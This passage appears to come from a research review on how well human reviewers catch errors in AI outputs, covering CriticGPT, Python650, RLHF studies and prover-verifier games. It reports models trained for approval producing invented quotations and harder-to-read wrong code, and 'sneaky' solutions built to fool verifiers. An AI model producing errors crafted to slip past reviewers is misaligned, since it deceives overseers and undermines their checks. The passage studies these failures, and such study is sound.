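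The most important cause, shorter reviews, makes the comparison with the models harder to interpret. Across the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include invented ones. The contractors' critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the models'. Part of the gap may therefore come from the contractors being more selective about what they reported, rather than being worse at finding bugs.

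The signal detection model from earlier shows how large that effect could be. Suppose two reviewers are equally able to tell flawed programs from sound ones, each with a d′ of 1.5. The one who raises false alarms on 5% of sound programs would detect 44% of the flawed ones, while the one who raises them on 40% would detect 89%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate d′ for the contractors, because the count of planted bugs they caught includes no sound programs.

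The contractors' choice of bugs probably put the models at a disadvantage. They favoured bugs that a model critic sometimes missed, which made the set harder for models than a random set would have been, but the models still caught more bugs than the programmers did.

The team also assembled a set of programs with natural bugs, each of which an earlier rater had given a low score while pointing out a clear problem. Reviewers' critiques were more often comprehensive on these programs than on the altered ones, and raters judged the natural bugs less severe. As McAleese and colleagues point out, however, a person had already caught every bug in the natural set. Such a set excludes bugs that people overlook, so it is bound to look easy, and these results don't rule out the suspicion that planted errors are easier to see than natural ones.

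### Reviews written with the critic's help

In a further comparison, contractors began with CriticGPT's critique already filled in. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added new ones.

Contractors aided by CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than unaided contractors, meaning that they left out fewer clear and severe problems. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own critiques, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Unaided contractors invented the fewest bugs.

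CriticGPT generated many candidate critiques and chose among them using a score that included a bonus for each passage criticised. The researchers could raise this bonus to get longer critiques, which identified more real problems but also more false ones. For a given rate of false claims, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than the model did alone. They improved on its critiques mainly by removing false claims, which suggests that checking an alleged bug was easier for them than finding one.

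The paper reports this comparison as preference rates on the natural bugs. Raters preferred assisted reviews to unaided ones 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's critiques to unaided reviews 62.8% of the time. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals; converted to the usual 95%, the interval for assisted reviews is roughly 56% to 65%. That is clearly above the 50% expected if help made no difference, but not distinguishable from the result for CriticGPT alone. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI summarizes the result as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time. That figure is how often raters preferred the assisted review, not the share of bugs caught or the increase in bugs caught.

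The critic did not always help. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems the critic had invented. In one experiment by McAleese and colleagues, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had twenty minutes per pair and could not run any code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, with or without critiques. The researchers suspect the comparison was lopsided because they had sampled the model many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but generated only one critique for each solution.

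### A second look at answers rated "flawless"

To investigate how many flaws raters miss in ordinary work, where no bugs are planted, McAleese and colleagues returned to ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of it was not code. CriticGPT critiqued each answer in a large subset, and whenever it flagged a possible problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

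The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had alleged a problem, while the 6% comes from answers that no critic had screened. If the critic was any good, the first set contained more flawed answers to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made reviewers four times as likely to notice a serious flaw.

How much this matters depends on how often the critic alleged a problem, which McAleese and colleagues do not state in their account of the recheck. Suppose it alleged one in 25 of every 100 answers, including all 6 that a second contractor would have marked down without a critique. Those 6 would make up 24% of the 25, even if the critiques helped nobody see anything. If the critic instead alleged a problem in 80 of every 100 answers, contractors would have marked down 19 of the 100, about three times as many as without critiques. The true figure could well be closer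 to 80 than to 25, since models of that period raised many spurious complaints, but the published numbers are not enough to tell.

There was no answer key for the verdicts either. A contractor may wrongly lower a rating after reading a critique that confidently alleges a flaw, or may miss the same flaw as the first rater when given no critique. Some of the 6% may also reflect harsher second raters rather than flaws the first raters missed.

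Both percentages estimate the share of accepted answers that were flawed, the quantity in the last column of the earlier table on accuracy. They don't give the miss rate, which also depends on how many flawed answers the first raters rejected. Suppose the raters accepted 1,000 answers, 60 of them flawed. Their miss rate would be 50% if they had rejected 60 other flawed answers, but 10% if they had rejected 540. The recheck does show that the first raters labeled hundreds of answers "flawless" that a second person, prompted by a critique, judged seriously defective.

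### Programs that annotators had to test

A year later, a different group of programmers appeared to miss almost no bugs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built several collections of correct and flawed solutions in *FindTheFlaws* for research on checking AI outputs. One of them, Python650, contains 648 short programs, each attempting a different competition problem. About half are correct programs written by people. In the rest, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug at the researchers' request. The team kept a flawed program only if it failed the original tests for its problem and GPT-4, when asked to look for a bug, judged it correct.

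Two annotators with programming expertise judged each program independently. An annotator who called a program wrong had to supply a test that it failed, and one who called it correct had to supply four tests that it passed. In one problem, the program should print the heights of the three tallest of ten hills. The flawed version sorts the heights correctly but skips any height equal to the one before it. If the tallest hills measure 100, 100 and 90 metres, it prints only 100 and 90. An annotator who thinks to check tied heights can find the bug and use the same case as the required failing test.

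Only 32 of the 648 programs needed a further opinion, because the annotators disagreed or both contradicted the original label. A university lecturer with a doctorate in computer science settled those cases.

Recchia and colleagues also estimated how well one annotator performs. On the 633 programs left after they removed unreliable items, the second annotator missed 7 of the 317 flawed programs (2.2%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 316 correct ones (0.9%). These rates give a d′ of about 4.4, compared with a highest d′ of about 1.5 in the moral experiment.

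The appendix describes the first annotator's verdicts as the standard for this estimate, so the 2.2% may partly measure agreement rather than correctness. A cruder calculation avoids that problem, and even its worst case gives a low miss rate. The annotators disagreed on 3.4% of the programs, about 22, which leaves about ten cases where both contradicted the original label. If all 32 programs were flawed and every verdict that contradicted the label was a miss, there would be 22 + 2 × 10 = 42 misses in about 650 verdicts on flawed programs, or 6.5%.

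### What explains the difference

| Study | Testing | What counted as a catch | Planted flaws caught without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Allowed | The review names the planted bug | Fewer than either model (chart only) |
| Recchia and colleagues | Tests required with every verdict | The annotator judges the program wrong | 97.8% |

The most obvious explanation is the testing rule. In an ordinary review, approving a program takes no effort, while objecting does. Python650 reversed this by requiring four tests to accept a program and only one to reject it. Annotators therefore had to work out what a program should do on particular inputs before they could accept it. A program with a rare bug can still easily pass four tests, and passing them is even weaker evidence of correctness if developers have trained the model to pass simple tests. The rule protects better against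 false alarms, because an annotator can produce a failing test for a correct program only by misreading the problem.

The problems also differed. A competition problem specifies exactly what output each input should produce, and a typical solution needs no specialised library. Requests to ChatGPT are less precise. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that should open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's version checks whether the file's full path begins with those characters, so it would also open a file in `/safedir-private`. A reviewer who tests one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder will see the right behaviour both times. The reviewer has to think like an attacker or already know about this mistake to find the flaw.

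The researchers kept only flawed programs that failed at least one test, which made the Python650 bugs easier to find. They also selected bugs that fooled GPT-4, which made them harder to find, though a bug that fools a model from 2023 may not fool a person. On the same programs, o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025, flagged 97.8% of the flawed ones, the same rate as the annotator, while the older GPT-4o flagged 58%.

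No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but the type of problem cannot be the whole explanation. When McAleese and colleagues gave their contractors competition problems without letting them run code, the contractors did poorly on the harder ones. The problems themselves and the time limit also made the task more difficult, so this result does not isolate the effect of testing. It does show that bugs can be hard to spot even when the specification is precise.

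Another part of Python650 suggests that the annotators' success depended on having something to test. After judging each program, they read two GPT-4 explanations, one arguing that the program was correct and the other that it was not, and described anything wrong with either. These explanations resemble reasoning chains much more than the programs do. The annotators were fairly good at rejecting explanations that reached the wrong verdict. With one annotator's judgement as the standard, the other missed 8.4% of them. But their descriptions of the problem matched in only 60% of cases.

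The annotators caught nearly every faulty program, but they did far worse at finding the flaw in explanations that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The two annotators' descriptions of the flaw matched in 26% of 314 such explanations, and in most cases only one of them had noticed a flaw. Recchia and colleagues attribute some of this to ambiguity, since people can reasonably differ about which sentence in a muddled explanation is the mistake, and a language model decided whether two descriptions matched. Even so, the pattern resembles that in the moral experiment, where people overlooked more errors when they accepted the conclusion. The annotators had just tested the program, so they knew the conclusion was right.

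### Professional developers who could test but did not have to

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems in twelve programs of 75 to 528 lines and analysed 72 reviews. The programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, were simple enough for any experienced developer to understand and came with tests that reviewers could run. The session recordings total more than fifty hours, or roughly forty minutes per review.

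Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Neither unfamiliar libraries nor a lack of professional experience can explain this result. Years of experience had no measurable association with finding a problem, although 29 people are too few to rule out a modest one. Most of the planted problems (64% to 78%, depending on the programming language) concerned how easy the code was to maintain, such as duplicated passages or comments that no longer matched the code. A test cannot reveal a misleading comment, and a reviewer may see duplicated code and decide not to mention it. The 50% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers miss code that gives wrong results.

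Tufano and colleagues also gave some developers a review written by ChatGPT as a starting point. It listed 42% of the planted problems on average, yet these developers also ended with a median of 50%. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and tended to stay on the lines it had mentioned. Across 24 reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 in the same number of reviews written from scratch. They saved no time and felt no more confident. They reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

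The estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted problem is almost exactly zero, but the 95% interval runs from about half to about double the odds for developers working alone, so a moderate benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. The result does not contradict the CriticGPT study, in which the model's critiques caught more bugs than people did and contractors mostly removed points from those critiques. A reviewer who stays close to a model's list will do about as well as the list. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments, so that it cannot narrow their search.

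### Few measurements on newer code

Since then, researchers studying code review have seldom measured how many planted bugs people catch. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing so. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files with planted faults, averaging 77 lines, for up to ten minutes each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Eye tracking showed that reviewers looked longer at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change.

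Khojah and colleagues did not count the faults that reviewers found, and they told reviewers in advance that nobody would assess their performance. An earlier eye-tracking study they cite linked looking longer at buggy code with finding more bugs, so the label may have helped reviewers find bugs. It is equally possible that they spent the extra time comparing the code with the prompt printed above it.

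Researchers still rely on older measurements because there are no newer ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a benchmark of AI code reviewers published in October 2026, warns against trusting AI-written reviews too much, citing a controlled study with the same findings as Tufano and colleagues' 2024 experiment. The ChatGPT reviews in that experiment came from GPT-4, and current models would probably list many more of the planted problems. It is unknown whether developers would then look for problems that the reviews didn't list.

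The code has also changed. McAleese and colleagues tested short programs with bugs that a reviewer could point to in one place, and warned that real bugs can be spread across many lines. AI agents now write changes that span many files. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later automated reviewer at OpenAI, built because AI-written code soon exceeds what people can check thoroughly. The paper notes that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. It measures the share of bugs the new reviewer catches using bugs that people had already found, which leaves out every bug that people missed.

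## Time-limited raters judging models trained for approval

Researchers choose the bugs they plant, but a model's own errors can change during training, and rewarding the model for people's approval may favour errors they overlook. Two experiments from 2024 examined how training changes what raters miss, giving raters between 45 seconds and ten minutes per item. In one, Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted 30–47% of wrong outputs before training and 48–70% after it. Other researchers have since found faults in the training code that may explain much of the rise, though not the high rates before training.

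### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. From the four possible answers to each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the right one and the most popular wrong one. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had established which was right. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. For the programming task, it had to write a Python program that solved a problem from APPS, a collection of hard algorithmic exercises.

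Both models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters each. The team first trained them to imitate existing answers and programs, then used reinforcement learning to increase their reward. For the reading model, the team did the reinforcement learning in two separate runs from the same starting point, each with a different reward. The task-specific reward came from a model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, collected in an earlier experiment on AI debate. The general reward came from a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one.

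The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on how student raters behaved in a pilot study. Those raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers gave a program full reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The raters' later verdicts correlated with this rule (0.59) almost as closely as with one another (0.63), and more closely than with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

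### Three minutes to check a long passage

For the reading questions, the team hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The team had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, but after a trial round it dropped people who were often wrong, agreed blindly with the model, wrote careless tests or submitted work that appeared to come from ChatGPT. Raters who hadn't been screened would probably have missed more errors.

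Raters had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. At roughly 0.75 words per token, a 5,000-token passage has about 3,750 words. An adult reading at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute would need more than 15 minutes to finish it, and gets through 720 words in three minutes. If the question, the options and the model's argument take up 150 of those words, the rater has time to read 570 words of the passage, or 15%. A rater can scan for names and phrases instead, but then has to trust that the lines they find are the ones that matter.

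The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own inputs. No rater saw the same question twice, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

Readers earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 otherwise. The students' pay depended on their stated confidence:

| Verdict on a program | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
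| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A student who thinks a program has an even chance of being correct can expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as real probabilities. Because "unsure" answers do not count as misses, paying people to guess probably raised the miss rate somewhat.

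### Miss rates before and after training

| Task and reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Rise in points | All verdicts in error, before | All verdicts in error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The rises of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the paper's abstract are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, raters missed 50% to 62% more wrong outputs after the models' training.

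The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each comparison. If each output received one verdict, the 95% interval for the rise is roughly 11 to 38 points for the task-specific reward and 5 to 32 points for programs. The rises are therefore unlikely to be chance, but their size is uncertain. The two reading figures before training also indicate the noise, since they differ by almost six points for the same starting model on different sets of questions.

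The error rate rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. It rose for 71% of raters under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general reward and 90% in programming, though the programming result barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049) because it comes from only ten students. Raters put in no less effort when judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

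On a question with two possible answers, a rater who guesses at random misses half of the wrong ones. Raters did only a little better than that before the model was trained, and worse afterwards. If about half of the model's answers were wrong, the 24-point rise in misses under the task-specific reward would alone have raised overall approval by 12 points. Approval rose by only 6, so raters must also have accepted fewer of the right answers, and over half of their verdicts were now wrong.

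Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge the answers to a sample of 160 questions. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose much less than in the main runs. On reading questions, the models' arguments were often unconvincing and raters tended to choose "unsure". This comparison suggests the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs harder to reject.

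Raters judged each answer or program as a whole and did not have to say where an argument went wrong, so the experiment does not measure how well they could locate errors.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

The researchers read the raters' written explanations alongside the outputs. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. In one case, the passage was about open-access journals, which are free to read. Before training, the model argued in general terms that publishers would gain money to invest. After training, it defended the same wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, including estimates that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. The rater agreed, citing the "statement and statistics".

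Real quotations could mislead too. In one story, the Belphins, who rule the Earth, are robots. The trained model argued that they were an alien race and quoted lines from the story, and a rater judged that it had supplied the evidence needed. A rater can confirm that the quotations are real, but has to know the rest of the story to see that they don't prove the claim, and the story takes more than three minutes to read.

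Training also removed some signs of faulty reasoning. The starting model sometimes defended one answer at the beginning of its argument and the other at the end, and raters noticed. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and its faulty causal reasoning was less obvious.

In the programming task, raters often looked for code that would fail on unusual inputs. In one problem, a cinema clerk sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program has to determine whether he can always give change. The starting model's program checked the notes of the previous two customers without making sure there were any, and a rater saw this straight away. The trained model's program handled such cases more carefully and passed all five tests the rater wrote, but it was still wrong.

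The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled branching, so raters relied more on testing and less on following the logic. In one pair, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. Raters found the error in the starting model's program because it was in a short, separate function, but they judged the trained model's program correct.

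### Faults in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to extend the experiment, as they explain in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* When they reran the reading task under the general reward, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The starting model that the original team released already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that understood the passages would not favor one letter so heavily, so they examined the code.

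Chandna and colleagues found that neither reward model had received the passage. Each scored an answer and its argument using only the question and the two options, so it could favour arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the text. The model being trained received the passage cut off at 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question. It judged 88.6% of them insufficient in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set. GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so its judgement is a reasonable guide.

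A model in this position can't learn to answer most questions correctly. It can only guess and then improve the argument for its guess, which is what the raters saw.

The code also cut off about 30–35% of the programming problems after 384 tokens and limited programs to the same length. The limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which would be a more mundane explanation for the unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the programming result.

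They then repaired the reading experiment under the general reward by giving both the model and the reward model the full passage. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. They also asked the model to reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. With the full passage available, training for approval made the model better at the task.

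### The ablation and the reply

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but restored the faults, again shortening the passages for the model and withholding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text had kept the model from learning. But the original pattern they were looking for, rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. The missing text was therefore not enough to produce that pattern, although they attribute the pattern entirely to it in their summary. The change of model or instructions must also have mattered, but they didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

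The pattern is also a weak test of what Wen and colleagues were studying. Guessing on two-option questions scores 50%, and the original model started only about two points above that, so its accuracy had little room to fall. A model can stay at 50% and still become much better at defending its wrong guesses, but only human raters could show whether that happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not recruit any.

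Wen and colleagues reply in the same article that the setup was deliberate. They wanted to study training under flawed supervision, so they used a reward model without the passage to imitate a person with no time to check a long text. They still call the effect unintended because they neither told the model to deceive nor rewarded it for deceiving people, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They add that common training software shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

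The comparison with a hurried person is somewhat reasonable, since a rater who can read 15% of a passage is close to one who can read none of it. But the earlier debate experiment, which the team cites as a precedent for judges without the text, gave those judges other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were real. The reward used here did not penalise invented quotations. The defence also explains only why the reward model lacked the passage, not why a study of whether training improves correctness should hide most of the text from the model that has to answer.

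Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they complain that the original paper never mentions these choices. An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper has a table of the inputs at each stage of training, and the reward model's row doesn't list the passage. But no other reading row lists it either, so most readers would assume the passage was an input that the table simply left out.

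### Which results the dispute leaves standing

The challenge seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF caused the rise on reading questions. The original experiment better supports a narrower claim, that training for approval can produce more persuasive errors when the reward can't distinguish truth from plausibility and the model can't determine the truth. Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry, noting that training on feedback from users rather than paid annotators has already given models an incentive to mislead people in real products.

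The programming result is more reliable, because the model received most of the problems in full and the reward did test the program, though crudely. But it is not direct evidence about RLHF either, because the reward was a rule based on two easy tests. It shows what can happen when developers train a model on the same shallow check that its raters later use.

Nobody has retested the human miss rates. Whatever went wrong in training, people with the full passage in front of them accepted 65–70% of the trained model's wrong answers. The dispute over training matters even less for the figures from before RLHF. Raters then accepted 41–47% of wrong answers to reading questions and 30% of wrong programs, even though the reading model's arguments sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence.

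The starting model's preference for B suggests that many of its answers were guesses, which limits how well these baseline rates apply to stronger models. A guess with a clumsy argument may be easier to reject than a mistake by a model that has read the passage closely. Raters could therefore accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong answers, though it would give fewer of them.

### Forty-five seconds for a school problem

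In the other experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models on school arithmetic problems and studied how easily people could check the solutions. They rewarded one model only for reaching the right answer, not for winning approval. Another also had to write solutions that a much smaller model could verify. To make the small model harder to fool, they had the large model write correct solutions and convincing incorrect ones in separate roles, and retrained the small model on the results in each round.

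In the main human experiment, 75 of OpenAI's contractors judged solutions as true or false, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. Every contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if time ran out. They got no feedback on their accuracy, and their pay did not depend on it. After removing four contractors who did no better than chance, the team had 15,983 judgements.

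The time limit was short even for school arithmetic. In the example that Kirchner and colleagues print, the problem is to find the weight of a container holding five animals. Not counting the sums, the problem and solution come to roughly 240 words, which take a minute to read at an ordinary pace. The instructions told contractors that they might not have time to read everything and that this was "by design".

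Contractors could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions by the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. As the model was trained to produce correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate. The solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where a person's check would be most useful.

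The paper shows these accuracies only in charts. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors. That figure combines misses with false alarms, and an unreadable solution could lead to either, so the miss rate may not have doubled.

The scoring also adds uncertainty, because contractors were told to judge the whole solution, but the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the key. If a contractor spotted a real error in a solution with the right answer, the researchers would have counted it as a false alarm.

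By contrast, when a model was trained to satisfy the small verifier, contractors judged its helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly over successive rounds. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged the starting model's. The model also became much better at the problems, but it improved only about half as much as it did when trained for correct answers alone. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

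### Solutions written to mislead

The solutions that the model wrote to deceive the small verifier also became harder for people to judge. OpenAI gives two examples from a problem that asks for the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna. The solution from an early round correctly works out that Shawna is 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36, a mistake a reader can spot from that line alone. The solution from a later round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15, and then correctly multiplies by five again to get 75. Every calculation is right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the error.

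In another late example, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to 4 gallons, so each flatmate pays $100. The true quotient is 2.875, which rounds up to 3 gallons, or $75 each. Rounding up is sensible here, and it draws attention away from the mistake in the division.

In a pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues, ten contractors working under a one-minute limit labelled a comparatively high share of the misleading solutions correctly, but the share fell over the rounds. The researchers warn that this result may be flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the fall, but practice couldn't, since it should have improved their labelling. The examples make a real increase in difficulty plausible, but the pilot does not provide a reliable miss rate.

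Both studies used the training reward to explain changes in human accuracy, but they found different effects. Training for correctness made school arithmetic solutions harder to judge in one study, while in the other it produced far fewer extra misses than training for approval. This is probably because the models wrote different kinds of text. The arithmetic solutions could become too long to follow, whereas the arguments in the reading task stayed short, and raters who found them unconvincing could say they were unsure. Unclear solutions and persuasive wrong ones both cause mistakes, but only the persuasive ones specifically encourage raters to accept them.

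### How much the clock explains

Neither team varied the time limit, so their results don't show how many of the misses came from time pressure. Contractors took longer over solutions by the model trained only for correctness, which suggests that the 45-second limit hurt more as the text got worse. Given how fast people read, more time would very likely have helped with the reading questions.

People can miss just as many errors without a strict time limit, though, if they lack the knowledge to check an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They mention no time limit per question. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. Five groups of 25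 people each saw different material alongside the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning chain | 54.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% | 0.54 |

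The d′ values, calculated from the two rates, don't fit Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning chain helped about as much, by making people more willing to accept right answers, but it didn't change the miss rate. With about 100 verdicts on wrong answers in each group, even the largest improvement in the miss rate, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

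Wen and colleagues gave raters a text that contained the answer but too little time to use it, while Palod and colleagues chose questions that most participants could not solve. In both studies, people could judge little more than how the argument sounded, and they accepted roughly half or more of the wrong answers.

Other human experiments since 2024 are less directly related to the original question. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This shows that false reasoning can persuade people, but not that training for approval produces it. *RLHS* (2025) compared a model trained by ordinary RLHF with one trained on feedback that takes simulated consequences into account. In the study with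 human participants, the second model scored higher on both true usefulness and ratings given in hindsight. Delayed feedback may therefore correct some of what raters miss at first, although usefulness to a user is not the same as the share of errors caught.

Much of the later work on legibility uses weaker models in place of people. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train a separate model to rewrite finished solutions so that less capable systems can check them, which means the model solving the problem doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores reasoning on length, repetition and backtracking, and on whether a weaker model can successfully continue from a partial chain. Such tests are much cheaper than thousands of timed human judgements. The contractors' results give some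 reason to expect that text a small model can check will also be easier for people to check, but they cover only school arithmetic.

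## How often annotators agree on the first wrong step

The raters in those timed experiments judged each answer as a whole. Process supervision needs people who can identify the first wrong step, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. When a model made the error itself, researchers have no answer key for its location, so they compare annotators with one another. Annotators agree almost perfectly on simple puzzles and poorly on solutions that reach the right answer through a doubtful step. Comparing annotators reveals a mistake whenever they disagree, but it misses cases where they agree on the wrong answer.

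### How researchers make step labels

Most teams test annotators before using their labels. For a study of school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues asked 91 candidates to find the first major mistake in solutions where three of the researchers had agreed on its location. The 21 who got at least three out of four right joined the project. Lightman and colleagues gave candidates 30 test questions and admitted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The people who passed went on to label most of PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 step labels.

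Luck affected who passed at that threshold. If every question counted equally, a candidate needed 23 matches to pass. Someone with a long-run match rate of 70% had a 28% chance of passing, and someone with a rate of 80% had a 24% chance of failing. The team also mixed further test questions into the work and removed labellers whose results fell too far.

Some annotation tasks need no expertise. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave ordinary annotators written guidelines and chains of reasoning about simple puzzles. In one chain, a model sorting four words alphabetically drops "hypochlorite" from the list at its fourth step.

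Studies also differ in the help they give annotators. Uesato and colleagues showed them a reference solution, as Zheng and colleagues did for ProcessBench. Lightman and colleagues gave only the correct final answer. They worried that a full solution would bias annotators towards one route, but thought the answer could help annotators clear up their own misunderstandings. For *MathDebugger*, a dataset of machine-written mathematics problems and answers, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had annotators solve each problem before judging it.

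Annotators usually stop at the first wrong step. In most of PRM800K, the task ended once a labeller marked a step negative, and Tyen and colleagues' annotators also skipped the remaining steps. Labelling every step instead requires a rule for steps that build on an earlier error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a dataset of reasoning about sound recordings, labels a later step wrong if it relies on the earlier false claim and correct if it avoids or retracts that claim.

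Teams settle disagreements between annotators in several ways. Tyen and colleagues collected at least three labels per chain and took the majority. Zheng and colleagues began with three annotators and added up to two more until three agreed. Liang and colleagues sent disagreements to experts. For *LSR-Ben*, a dataset of scientific and logical reasoning, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let annotators who disagreed read one another's reasons over two rounds and change their minds. Lightman and colleagues don't report how often labellers agreed, only the pass mark for the test questions.

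### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can be high by chance. If two people each flag 10 of 100 solutions at random, they will agree on about 82 of them, because both leave most solutions unflagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators check 100 solutions. Both flag the same 4, and each flags another 6 that the other accepts. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, so their observed agreement is 88%. But their chance agreement is 82%, so κ = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to any fixed number of annotators per item.

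Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

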